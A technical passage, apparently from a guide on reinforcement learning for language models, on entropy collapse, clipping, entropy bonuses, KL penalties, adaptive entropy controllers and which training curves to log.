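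Cui and colleagues also used the fit to make forecasts for the Qwen2.5 models. They estimated a and b from the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and a and b changed smoothly with model size.

A close fit is weaker evidence for a law than it may seem. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whatever the causal relation between them. The exponential form isn't very distinctive either, because exp(H) is nearly linear over the narrow range from 0 to 0.6 nats. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies using other models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns.

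### Whether low entropy limits accuracy

If low entropy causes the plateau, keeping entropy higher should let performance improve further. Cui and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. A KL penalty towards the reference model kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. Two methods that restrict updates on high-covariance tokens raised both entropy and accuracy, but among those runs entropy didn't predict performance.

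In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but decided each reward by a fair coin flip, regardless of the answer. With clipping, entropy fell steadily and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark sometimes declined. Entropy rose without clipping, yet accuracy still often improved. On harder training problems, validation accuracy drifted up and down without much improvement, and they report a case in which entropy fell while the policy settled on a worse solution. They conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

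The covariance rule leaves out second-order effects, so it can miss changes in entropy under random rewards. These rewards are uncorrelated with the policy's probabilities, so the rule predicts no average change. But suppose a random update to the 0.9/0.1 policy is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by e. Entropy becomes either 0.166 or 0.542, and the average of 0.354 is above the starting value of 0.325. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate that with two options and no clipping, random rewards raise entropy on average when the more likely option has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise.

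These two sets of experiments are compatible. In ordinary runs without entropy control, low entropy is a good sign that a run has little left to gain, which can help in deciding whether to continue. But forcing entropy up won't necessarily help. The random-reward runs show that entropy can fall without accuracy improving, and that accuracy can improve while entropy rises. However, random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so these runs can't test whether a policy with an informative reward stops improving because it no longer tries new solutions. Turning clipping off also changes the size of the updates as well as the entropy.

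Other evidence suggests that entropy can be too high as well as too low. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), different clipping thresholds made entropy collapse, stay stable or grow rapidly, and the stable runs were the most accurate on mathematics. Verma describes runs in which entropy didn't collapse but accuracy still fluctuated, and concludes that preserving entropy isn't enough on its own.

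Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. They trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, where an agent uses tools to complete everyday digital tasks and unit tests check the outcome. Runs with higher cumulative entropy scored higher on test problems, especially on AppWorld. Differences in entropy that appeared only in the last steps hardly affected accuracy. This is a correlation across algorithms that also differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that early exploration determines what a policy finds.

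### What a collapsed policy loses

A policy with almost no entropy gives nearly the same response every time. If it always fails a problem in the same way, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Chen, Shi and colleagues cite Shen's related bound, which limits the norm of the policy gradient to at most twice the policy's entropy.

Single-attempt accuracy may not show what a policy loses when its entropy falls. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both average 50% accuracy on a single attempt, but with eight independent attempts per problem, the first policy solves about 99.6% of problems at least once, while the second still solves 50%. Petrenko and colleagues describe GRPO training as improving single-attempt accuracy but reducing success over many attempts.

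Entropy collapse can also damage later training. Petrenko and colleagues took Qwen3-8B policies trained on mathematics and continued training them on AppWorld, and also did the reverse. Averaged over three seeds, policies first trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, learned the second task worse than policies first trained with methods that preserved entropy. Anyone planning another stage of training therefore has a reason to care about entropy even if current accuracy looks fine.

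The model's confidence may also become less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning a larger gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Clipping and entropy

Clipping affects entropy because its two bounds constrain different tokens. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can never reach it, since 1.2 · 0.9 is more than 1. The upper bound mostly limits how much probability rare tokens with positive advantages can gain, and those gains raise entropy. The lower bound limits how much probability penalized tokens can lose, and for rare tokens those losses lower entropy.

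Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how clipped updates would have changed entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with a verifiable mathematics reward (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*). Updates stopped at the upper clipping bound would mostly have raised entropy, and those stopped at the lower bound would mostly have lowered it. Loosening the upper bound or tightening the lower one should therefore raise entropy.

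*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* tested both changes. With the lower threshold at 0.1, entropy rose throughout training, but at 0.2 or more it fell rapidly towards zero. Entropy fell early for every value of the upper threshold, then rebounded and kept growing when the threshold was large. Chen, Shi and colleagues made the thresholds depend on a token's probability. Entropy rose steadily when they allowed larger increases for rare tokens and smaller ones for common tokens, and fell steadily when they applied the same pattern to decreases.

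Clipping can determine whether entropy rises or falls even when it affects very few tokens. In the random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

Clipping also limits how fast entropy can change. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays within the clip range, the new entropy is between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times the old entropy. Entropy can still collapse within these bounds, since at ε = 0.2 it could fall by 20% per batch, or by about 99% over 20 batches.

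Numerical rounding can interfere with these bounds. Training software often stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. At a probability of 0.01, rounding can change the log-probability by up to 0.016, so the ratio can be off by about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors raise the ratio on average, so updates hit the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often, which tends to lower entropy.

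With this rounding removed and training switched to the more precise float16 format, entropy in a DAPO run on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. DAPO's clipping should raise entropy, because its upper threshold (0.28) is larger than its lower one (0.2). However, the run made both changes at once, and the average bias from rounding is tiny (less than 0.01% at a probability of 0.01, if the errors are independent). Float16 also reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training software, which may explain part of the change. It makes sense to check numerical precision before changing a coefficient in response to an entropy collapse.

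### Repeated updates on the same batch

Many runs update the policy several times on each batch of responses. Updates after the first are slightly off-policy because the policy has changed since it generated the responses. They push the same tokens further in the same direction, using advantages computed for the old policy.

Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO, with two passes over each batch, reduced policy entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, which computes each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, updated once per batch and reduced entropy considerably less. GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because a variant called LOOP skips the division and still behaved much like GRPO.

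Xu and colleagues saw no such benefit. In their GRPO runs, entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps, whether they made eight updates per batch or one. In their main experiments, methods with one update per batch used a learning rate almost three times as high. If this comparison used the same rates, the higher one may have hidden some of the difference. The starting model could also explain the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is specialized in mathematics, so its likely answers are often right and the covariance is large from the start. Petrenko and colleagues expect collapse in this situation even without repeated updates. Updating once per batch seems to remove one cause of collapse, but not the main one.

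### Sampling temperature

Sampling at a higher temperature may preserve entropy for some reason other than the extra rare tokens it produces. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem in earlier work on a method called AEPO. The theorem concerns a training term that raises the probability of correct responses without subtracting a baseline. This term raises entropy relative to ordinary sampling when the responses come from a high-temperature version of the policy, and lowers it when they come from a low-temperature version.

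Suppose both tokens in the two-token example are correct. At a temperature of 2, the 0.9/0.1 policy samples them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Training on these samples pulls the policy towards 0.75/0.25, which has more entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling probabilities are 0.988 and 0.012, so training lowers the policy's entropy. At a temperature of 1, training doesn't pull the policy in either direction on average.

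Li and colleagues then tested the effects of sampling and weighting separately. In one run they sampled at the ordinary temperature but reweighted the tokens as if they had come from the high-temperature policy, and entropy stayed stable. In another they sampled at the high temperature but reweighted the tokens back to the ordinary policy, and entropy collapsed. The weights affected entropy, but having more rare samples didn't help on its own. If a codebase fully corrects for the sampling temperature, raising the temperature may therefore do little to keep entropy from falling. These runs combined the extra term with GRPO and a verifiable reward, so the result may not hold for every way of changing the temperature.

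### Entropy and diversity in preference-trained models

The covariance rule applies to any reward because it uses only advantages. But the experiments so far in this section used verifiable or random rewards, not human preferences, so the entropy–accuracy fit and the measured effects of clipping may not carry over to learned reward models.

The fit is unlikely to hold for gold reward throughout a long run. In the formula, R rises whenever entropy falls. With a learned reward model, gold reward often peaks and then declines, so if entropy keeps falling past the peak, no values of a and b can fit both the rise and the decline. Proxy reward might still follow the formula.

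The timing may differ as well. A researcher on the overoptimization experiments of Gao and colleagues recalled, without the data to hand, that entropy typically fell roughly linearly over training, sometimes slightly faster at the start, and fluctuated more than KL. That is much more gradual than the 73% loss in the first twelfth of training on verifiable tasks. One possible reason is that a reward model keeps giving different scores to responses after a pass/fail reward would have marked them all correct, so the covariance doesn't vanish so early. This recollection is weak evidence, though, and the models and algorithms also differed.

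Researchers have measured output diversity more often than policy entropy in preference-trained models. The two are related but not interchangeable, because a policy can vary its wording a great deal while always giving the same answer.

In *SuperHF* (2023), the KL coefficient strongly affected the diversity of completions. The method uses a reward model but trains in repeated rounds of supervised learning instead of policy-gradient updates. Two LLaMA runs differed only in their KL penalty. The run without a penalty reached the highest rewards, but its completions were very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower, and completions were almost as varied as the base model's. Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied completions.

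*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found the same trade-off in RLHF. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 lowered the reward model's score but increased diversity, averaged over several measures of how similar the responses were to one another. Raising the sampling temperature during training also increased diversity, but by less. The paper cites work by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that KL strongly influences this trade-off.

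One study compared only two values of β and the other only two runs, so they can't show how diversity changes over the whole range of β. The lower reward also doesn't prove that the responses were worse, because both studies measured reward with a reward model. Some of the reward lost at a larger β may have come from exploiting that model's errors.

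## Setting an entropy coefficient or an entropy target

An entropy bonus raises the advantage of tokens the policy rarely picks and lowers the advantage of tokens it picks often. A given entropy coefficient α can slow the fall of entropy, stop it or make entropy rise, depending on how strongly rewards favour the likely tokens at that point in the run. How strongly they do so changes during training, so an α that works at step 50 can be too large at step 500.

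### What the bonus adds to each token's advantage

Petrenko and colleagues prove that adding α · H to the objective has exactly the same effect on the gradient as replacing each token's advantage A(a) with

A(a) − α · (ln π(a) + H)

The term in brackets is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability, so it is negative for rare tokens. For the 0.9/0.1 policy at α = 0.1, the common token's advantage falls by 0.02 and the rare token's rises by 0.20.

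Putting the new advantage into the covariance rule gives

ΔH ≈ −η · ( Cov(ln π, A) − α · Var(ln π) )

Entropy therefore stops falling when

α = Cov(ln π, A) / Var(ln π)

If only the common token earns a reward of 1, the balance is at 0.198/0.435 = 0.455. It is at 2.5 for a 0.6/0.4 policy and at 0.22 for a 0.99/0.01 policy. With α fixed at 0.22, entropy would fall until the policy reached 0.99/0.01 and then stay there. (With ordinary gradients the balance point differs somewhat once there are more than two tokens.)

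Language-model runs need a much smaller α, because all the tokens in a response share its advantage and most have little to do with whether the answer is right. In Cui and colleagues' first training step, the covariance averaged only 0.003 per token. If the variance of the log-probabilities was about 0.5, which is a guess, the balance was near α = 0.006.

The balance also disappears when all responses to a prompt receive the same reward. Their advantages are then zero, so the covariance is zero and any positive α raises entropy on that prompt. Such prompts become more common as the policy masters its training problems.

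### Why a large vocabulary makes α hard to set

Suppose each response is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and one good token earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Under an entropy bonus with coefficient α, the optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the token's reward. The table shows the probability of the good token. The last column replaces the bonus with a KL penalty, also with coefficient α, towards a reference policy that gives the good token a probability of 90%.

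| Coefficient | Entropy bonus, 2 tokens | Entropy bonus, 100,000 tokens | KL penalty, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | >99.99% | 99.98% | >99.99% |
| 0.1 | >99.99% | 18% | >99.99% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.15% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.003% | 96% |

With 100,000 tokens, the policy picks the good token 99.98% of the time at α = 0.05, but doubling α to 0.1 makes it pick a bad token most of the time. Each bad token is still 22,000 times less likely than the good one at α = 0.1, but there are 99,999 of them. Even at α = 0.05, about a fifth of 1,000-token responses would contain a bad token. With a KL penalty, the good token never falls below its 90% probability under the reference, and no bad token rises above its own reference probability, however large β becomes.

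The problem gets worse with longer responses. Uniformly random text over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 11.5 nats of entropy per token, or about 11,500 nats in a 1,000-token response. In GRPO-style code, α usually multiplies a response's summed entropy, just as β multiplies its summed KL. At α = 0.001, random text would get a bonus of 11.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The correct-answer reward would exceed this bonus only if α were below about 0.00009. Training starts from coherent text and improves it locally, so it may never reach the random optimum. But a policy that has drifted far enough towards randomness gains more from becoming more random than from returning to coherent text.

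Similarly, Shen (2025) argues in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that entropy bonuses help in robotics and games but help little in language models because the space of responses is enormous and very few of them are good.

### Measured values of α

Cui and colleagues tried four fixed values of α on mathematics with a verifiable reward. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus hardly affected the collapse in entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy stayed level, but the run did no better than their other methods. The usable values therefore spanned less than a factor of ten. The Skywork team found that the outcome also depended on the training data, so a value tuned on one dataset may fail on another.

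An α that is too large can look fine for hundreds of steps. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with α = 0.01, entropy began to grow uncontrollably only after about 400 steps, so a sweep of 200-step runs would not have revealed the problem. As entropy grew, response length rose sharply and the text became less constrained.

Their accuracy figures also show that a policy can become more random without exploring more usefully. The best checkpoint with the bonus averaged 47.8% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO without it. But with 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the policy with the bonus solved 50.1% of the problems at least once, compared with 59.8% for the GRPO policy, even though extra entropy ought to help most when there are many attempts.

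*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two failures on mathematics. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and exploded when they added an entropy term directly. With a learned reward, an entropy term can ruin the generated text, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' OPT-1.3B run.

### Adjusting α towards a target entropy

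If no fixed α suits a whole run, code can measure the entropy and change α in response. The standard rule comes from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for robot control, in the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. After each update,

new α = α + step size · (target entropy − measured entropy)

so α grows while entropy is below the target and shrinks while it is above. Like the KL controller of Ziegler and colleagues, this rule accumulates past errors and can overshoot.

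The Skywork team used a variant that reduces this risk. It raises a stored coefficient by a fixed step when entropy is below the target and lowers it by the same step when entropy is above. It applies the entropy bonus only while entropy is at or below the target. With a target of 0.2 nats on mathematics and code, entropy mostly stayed above the target while test scores kept improving.

Petrenko and colleagues set the target to the policy's entropy in the first iteration. Their coefficient starts at 0.001, doubles after each iteration with entropy below the target and halves after each iteration with entropy above it. Its sign flips when it reaches its minimum size, so the controller can also push entropy down, which a bonus that can only be positive cannot do.

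They apply this controller to REPO (Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization), which changes the advantages directly. One version, REPO-D, is mathematically an entropy bonus, but it needs only the log-probability of the sampled token. Computing the entropy exactly requires the scores of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 32,000-token trajectory and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those scores take up 12.8 GB at four bytes each. They needed larger GPUs to use the exact bonus with their 32-billion-parameter model.

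The version they tested most, REPO-R, also multiplies the adjustment by the size of the advantage:

A(a) − ζ · |A(a)| · (ln π(a) + H)

Here ζ is the adaptive coefficient, capped at 0.05. Rare tokens gain extra advantage in correct responses and get a lighter penalty in incorrect ones. When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, A is zero and the adjustment vanishes. Unlike a plain entropy bonus, REPO-R therefore doesn't push the policy towards randomness on prompts it has already mastered.

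Li and colleagues control entropy through a temperature. Their method gives each token in a correct response an extra advantage proportional to its probability in a temperature-adjusted copy of the policy divided by its ordinary probability. The copy uses a high temperature when entropy is below a set level and a low one otherwise. For the 0.9/0.1 policy and a temperature of 2, the ratio is 0.83 for the common token and 2.5 for the rare one, so the rare token receives three times as much extra advantage. They report an average improvement of about 20% over GRPO on seven reasoning benchmarks with verifiable rewards. The method still requires a target entropy, two temperatures and a weight for the extra term.

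### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

The vocabulary problem comes from tokens that no sensible text would contain, so another remedy is to exclude them when computing the entropy. Shen's AEnt keeps a smaller set of tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the entropy of that distribution. It also adjusts the coefficient automatically. In the example with one good token, keeping 20 tokens instead of 100,000 raises the good token's optimal probability at α = 0.1 from 18% to 99.9%. Shen reports consistent gains over the baselines on mathematics.

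SIREN, from *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), limits which positions the entropy term covers as well as which tokens. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. It then applies the entropy term only at the positions with the highest entropy, which tend to be where the response could continue in several sensible ways. It also pulls entropy toward a reference level instead of rewarding it without limit. On AIME 2024 and 2025, SIREN improved the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 6.6 points over earlier entropy methods.

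Cao and colleagues instead apply a KL penalty to tokens where entropy is already low, and a stronger one where those tokens also have high covariance, so that near-certain choices don't become even more certain. They also order the training problems from easy to hard. To measure difficulty, they sample several solutions to each problem, group them by final answer and compute the entropy over the groups. Problems with more varied answers come later. In their tests on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the combination did better than other entropy methods, though part of the gain may come from the ordering.

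SIREN and Cao and colleagues' method are more compatible than they look, because both avoid the main fault of the plain entropy bonus. The plain bonus rewards the policy for becoming random even where it is rightly sure of the next token.

### Changing the updates instead of the objective

The remaining remedies add no bonus. They weaken the updates that lower entropy or strengthen those that raise it.

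Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, by Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both far from average in the same direction. Clip-Cov randomly selects about 0.02% of all tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of them for a 7-billion-parameter model, and penalizes their divergence from the policy that generated them. Cui and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. They had to use a ten times smaller share of tokens for the larger model, so these settings don't transfer across sizes.

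DAPO's raised upper clip bound of 0.28 is simpler, but it is fixed, so it can't stop entropy from climbing too far. ADAPO, by Petrenko and colleagues, makes the bound adaptive. It raises the bound by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and lowers it by 5% when entropy is above, keeping the bound between 0.2 and 0.32. From the starting value of 0.28, the bound can reach its maximum in three steps and its minimum in seven.

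Chen, Shi and colleagues use their probability-dependent clip bounds to make entropy follow a planned curve. In one of their schedules, the floor is 20% of the initial entropy, and the ceiling falls linearly from the initial entropy to the floor. If a run starts at 0.25 nats, for example, the floor is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.15 halfway through. The code switches to clip bounds that raise entropy when it reaches the floor, and to bounds that lower it when it exceeds the ceiling. Entropy therefore oscillates in a narrowing band, which allows exploration early and a more deterministic policy at the end.

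On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), by Xu and colleagues, has no target and no coefficient to tune. For every batch it

1. estimates from the covariance rule how much each token's update will change entropy;
2. adds up the increases (call the total U) and the decreases (D);
3. computes λ = (D − U)/(D + U);
4. multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ.

If U is 4 and D is 6, then λ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8, so the estimated net change is zero. OPEFO keeps entropy roughly at its existing level, but it can't restore entropy the policy has already lost, and small errors in the estimate can accumulate.

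### How the remedies compare

Xu and colleagues tested several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifiable mathematics reward. The accuracy column shows the average across six benchmarks. The last column shows the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Method | What to tune | Entropy | Accuracy | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | Collapses | 45.5% | 59.8% |
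| GRPO, one update per batch | – | Collapses | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Fixed bonus, α = 0.01 | α | Explodes after 400 steps | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Raised upper clip bound | One bound | Falls less, oscillates | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | Share of tokens, covariance range | – | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | Share of tokens, penalty | – | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | Nothing | Stable | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Updating once per batch gained 4.6 points even though entropy still collapsed, and OPEFO added only another 2.3. The one-update runs also used a higher learning rate. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-4B, where GRPO scored 44.8%, one update per batch scored 50.1% and OPEFO scored 51.9%. The published 4B averages for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov don't match their individual benchmark scores, which average about 50.3% for both methods.

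OPEFO's advantage is hard to explain. Its average λ over training was about 0.001, so it typically changed the weight of an update by a tenth of a percent. A version with λ fixed at 0.001 scored 49.8%, about the same as no correction, although a small correction could matter because the net drift in entropy is also small. The benefit must then come from the variation in λ between batches, or partly from chance. Xu and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which favours runs that fluctuate. Their results for many attempts are also noisy. The share of problems solved by the fixed-bonus policy fell from 46.9% with 8 attempts to 43.9% with 16, which can't happen if the attempts come from one set of samples.

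Petrenko and colleagues ran three seeds per method on the AppWorld agent tasks. The table gives task completion on the normal test set and the change in entropy from the initial policy to the best checkpoint.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Entropy | Qwen3-32B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −64% | 67% | −57% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48% | −6% | 71% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | −9% | 73% | +7% |
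| DAPO | 51% | +40% | 73% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | −2% | 78% | +102% |
| RLOO, one update per batch | 53% | +4% | 77% | −36% |

An adaptive coefficient made the ordinary entropy bonus workable, holding entropy near its initial level in the 8B model. REPO-R did slightly better in both models, but by less than the spread between seeds. ADAPO improved on DAPO in both models, although entropy in the 32B model still doubled. ADAPO's upper clip bound can't go below 0.2, so the method can stop encouraging entropy but can't reduce it.

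Without any entropy control, RLOO matched or nearly matched the best method. With the 32B model, it scored highest on AppWorld's harder test set, at 61% against 58% for ADAPO, while losing more than a third of its entropy. On competition mathematics, all the methods scored within a few points of each other, whether entropy halved or more than doubled.

Both comparisons suggest trying one update per batch before adding an entropy term. Where asynchronous training makes that impractical, an adaptive method is a better choice than a fixed α. ADAPO suits a codebase that already uses DAPO's clipping, and REPO-R suits runs where entropy may also need to be lowered.

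### Weighting the entropy half of the KL penalty

All of these results come from verifiable rewards. With preference data, people usually raise entropy to get varied responses rather than to find a correct answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tests this use of entropy by weighting the two halves of the KL penalty separately, with w on entropy and β on cross-entropy. Setting w/β = 1 gives the ordinary KL penalty, and w/β = 2 adds an entropy bonus with coefficient β.

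The optimal policy is then the ordinary optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/w and renormalized. This works like a sampling temperature of w/β, but applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, so it never changes which response is most likely. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives both the same probability. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time at w = 0.1, 99.9% at w = 0.2 and 80% at w = 1.

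The experiments used a loss modelled on DPO rather than online reinforcement learning:

loss = −log σ( w · ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − β · ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) )

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with β = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11. They compared the results with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. The separate weight gave a better trade-off in all nine pairings. Compared with sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens, it did better in six of the nine. Quality declined as the ratio grew, but the text never became mostly nonsense.

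More diversity helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. A second model, trained on a broad set of chat and reasoning preferences, gave 128 answers to each problem. With a ratio of 1.2, it solved 10% more of the hardest grade-school problems than with ordinary DPO and 4% more than with DPO at a higher temperature. It needed 84 samples to match DPO with 128. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, and also on hard ones when the model had a single attempt. The hard group came from a sample of only 200 problems, so these percentages are imprecise. Ratios slightly above 1 also improved both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions.

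Training stayed stable at high ratios, even though a modest bonus ruined the text in the vocabulary example, because the offline loss compares only responses in the dataset. A larger w reduces the gap the loss requires between them. For a pair that the reference finds equally likely, a modelled win probability of 73% requires a log-ratio of 10 at w = 0.1 and 0.9 at w = 1.1. The loss does not reward the policy for putting probability on random tokens. A w/β of 2 is therefore not a guide for online runs, and the researchers note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller.

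For preference-trained chat models, ratios between 1 and 2 are reasonable to try offline. The fully proportional setting, w = 1, isn't a good default because much of the disagreement in preference data is noise. Annotators in this dataset disagreed about 37% of the time, and some exaggeration of the majority view filters out errors.

### Entropy as the only restraint on a learned reward

An entropy bonus needs no reference model, so it would be convenient if it could replace the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this on summarization with a learned reward model and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained with RLOO and subtracted from the reward

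(α/|y|) · ln π(y)

where |y| is the length of the response. Without the division by length, the policy could earn more simply by writing more. GPT-4o mini judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, the policies quickly overoptimized at every value of α. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ made the 1B and 6.9B runs stable. But the 1B model did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with α = 0, so the lower learning rate had stabilized it, not the entropy bonus. The 2.8B model overoptimized at all six values of α, even at half that rate, and never beat its starting point, although it had trained well at 10⁻⁶ with a KL penalty.

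Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in those that stayed stable. Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy bonus to reward lower entropy and test whether the bonus had contributed to the failures. The 1B model then trained at 10⁻⁶ without overoptimizing and reached competitive win rates. The reversal didn't fix training for the 2.8B model, where small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones again led to overoptimization.

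This is probably because the entropy bonus does nothing to return the policy to sensible text. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and pulls it back. An entropy bonus increases as the policy's samples become less likely, even when they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In these runs, the KL between successive policies kept growing, and tightening PPO's clip range to 0.0001 didn't prevent overoptimization in the 2.8B model.

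Çağatan and Akgün used one seed per setting, one dataset and one family of models, so the unexpected result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be chance. The central finding is more secure, because the failures were large and occurred across many settings. It also fits the theory, in which an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards uniformly random text. The experiments didn't combine a small bonus with a KL penalty, so they are evidence only against replacing the penalty with a bonus.

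The same objective works offline. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a popular variant of DPO without a reference model, follows from entropy-regularized reward maximization with length normalization and a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses added. They suggest that the dataset and the margin keep offline training stable. As with the separate entropy weight, success on a fixed set of responses doesn't carry over to a policy trained on responses it generates itself.

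### Choosing a target, and when α should be zero

An entropy target in nats copied from another run can have a very different effect on a model that starts at a different entropy. Petrenko and colleagues' figures imply an initial entropy of about 0.14 nats for the 8B model on AppWorld and 0.51 for the 32B model. A target of 0.2 would force the smaller model's entropy up by over 40% but allow the larger model's to fall by 60%. It is safer to measure the initial entropy on the training prompts, at the run's sampling temperature, and set the target as a fraction of that value.

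The experiments don't establish what fraction of the initial entropy is best to keep. REPO and ADAPO aim for 100%, Chen, Shi and colleagues let entropy fall to 20%, and the 32B RLOO policy did very well after losing 36%. For a verifiable reward, a floor of about half the initial entropy is a reasonable first choice, with no intervention while entropy is above it. The floor could be higher if another stage of training will follow, since a collapsed policy learns the next task worse. With DAPO's clip range, a ceiling is also worth setting, because entropy in the 32B run quadrupled without one.

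With a learned reward model, α should normally be zero. The KL penalty already rewards variety among responses that are likely under the reference policy. If responses are too uniform, raising β is safer than adding α, though it will lower the proxy reward somewhat.

α should also start at zero for verifiable rewards. Many runs end before entropy limits them, and a collapse may come from repeated updates on one batch or from low-precision log-probabilities, which a bonus would only mask. If entropy still falls below the floor while accuracy on held-out problems has stopped improving, an adaptive bonus is worth testing from a checkpoint saved before the fall. Comparing it with an unchanged run from the same checkpoint, on both single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy, will show whether the added entropy finds new solutions or only adds noise.

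## Reading reward, KL and entropy curves together

A wrong coefficient is hard to recognize from one curve. KL can rise because of steady improvement, reward hacking or a logging bug, and the other curves are needed to tell which. Some direct evidence that the extra curves help comes from *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents read the curves of a GRPO run and chose the settings for its next stage. When the agents were given only the reward, the mean test score fell from 61.5% to 49.5%.

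### What to log from the first step

| Quantity | How to log it | What it helps detect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Without the KL penalty, plus its spread within each prompt | Progress, and prompts that teach nothing |
| Penalty | β times the KL, in reward units | A penalty that outweighs the gains |
| KL | Per response and per token, from the original model | Drift, and how much of it comes from length |
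| Policy entropy | Per token, at the sampling temperature | Collapse or growing randomness |
| Response length | Median, and the share cut off at the limit | Padding and truncation |
| Held-out quality | New prompts, scored by people or a judge not used in training | Overoptimization |
| Variety | Share of distinct answers among samples for one prompt | Loss of alternatives that entropy can miss |

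The gradient norm and the share of clipped tokens cost almost nothing to add.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring variety by tracking the share of unique responses in each GRPO group. Long responses nearly always differ somewhere in their wording, so counting distinct final answers makes more sense for mathematics. For chat, a judge can group responses by meaning. The guide treats a shrinking reward spread as a sign of identical responses, but the spread also shrinks when the policy solves a problem in several different ways.

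Reward minus the KL penalty is a poor substitute for separate reward and KL curves. Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy earns a reward of 1.0 at 10 nats and later 1.5 at 20 nats. The net reward is 0.5 both times, so the run looks finished although the policy is still changing quickly. Net reward can also rise because of a bug. If a faulty estimate puts the KL at −10 nats, the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.5. Net rewards also aren't comparable between runs with different values of β.

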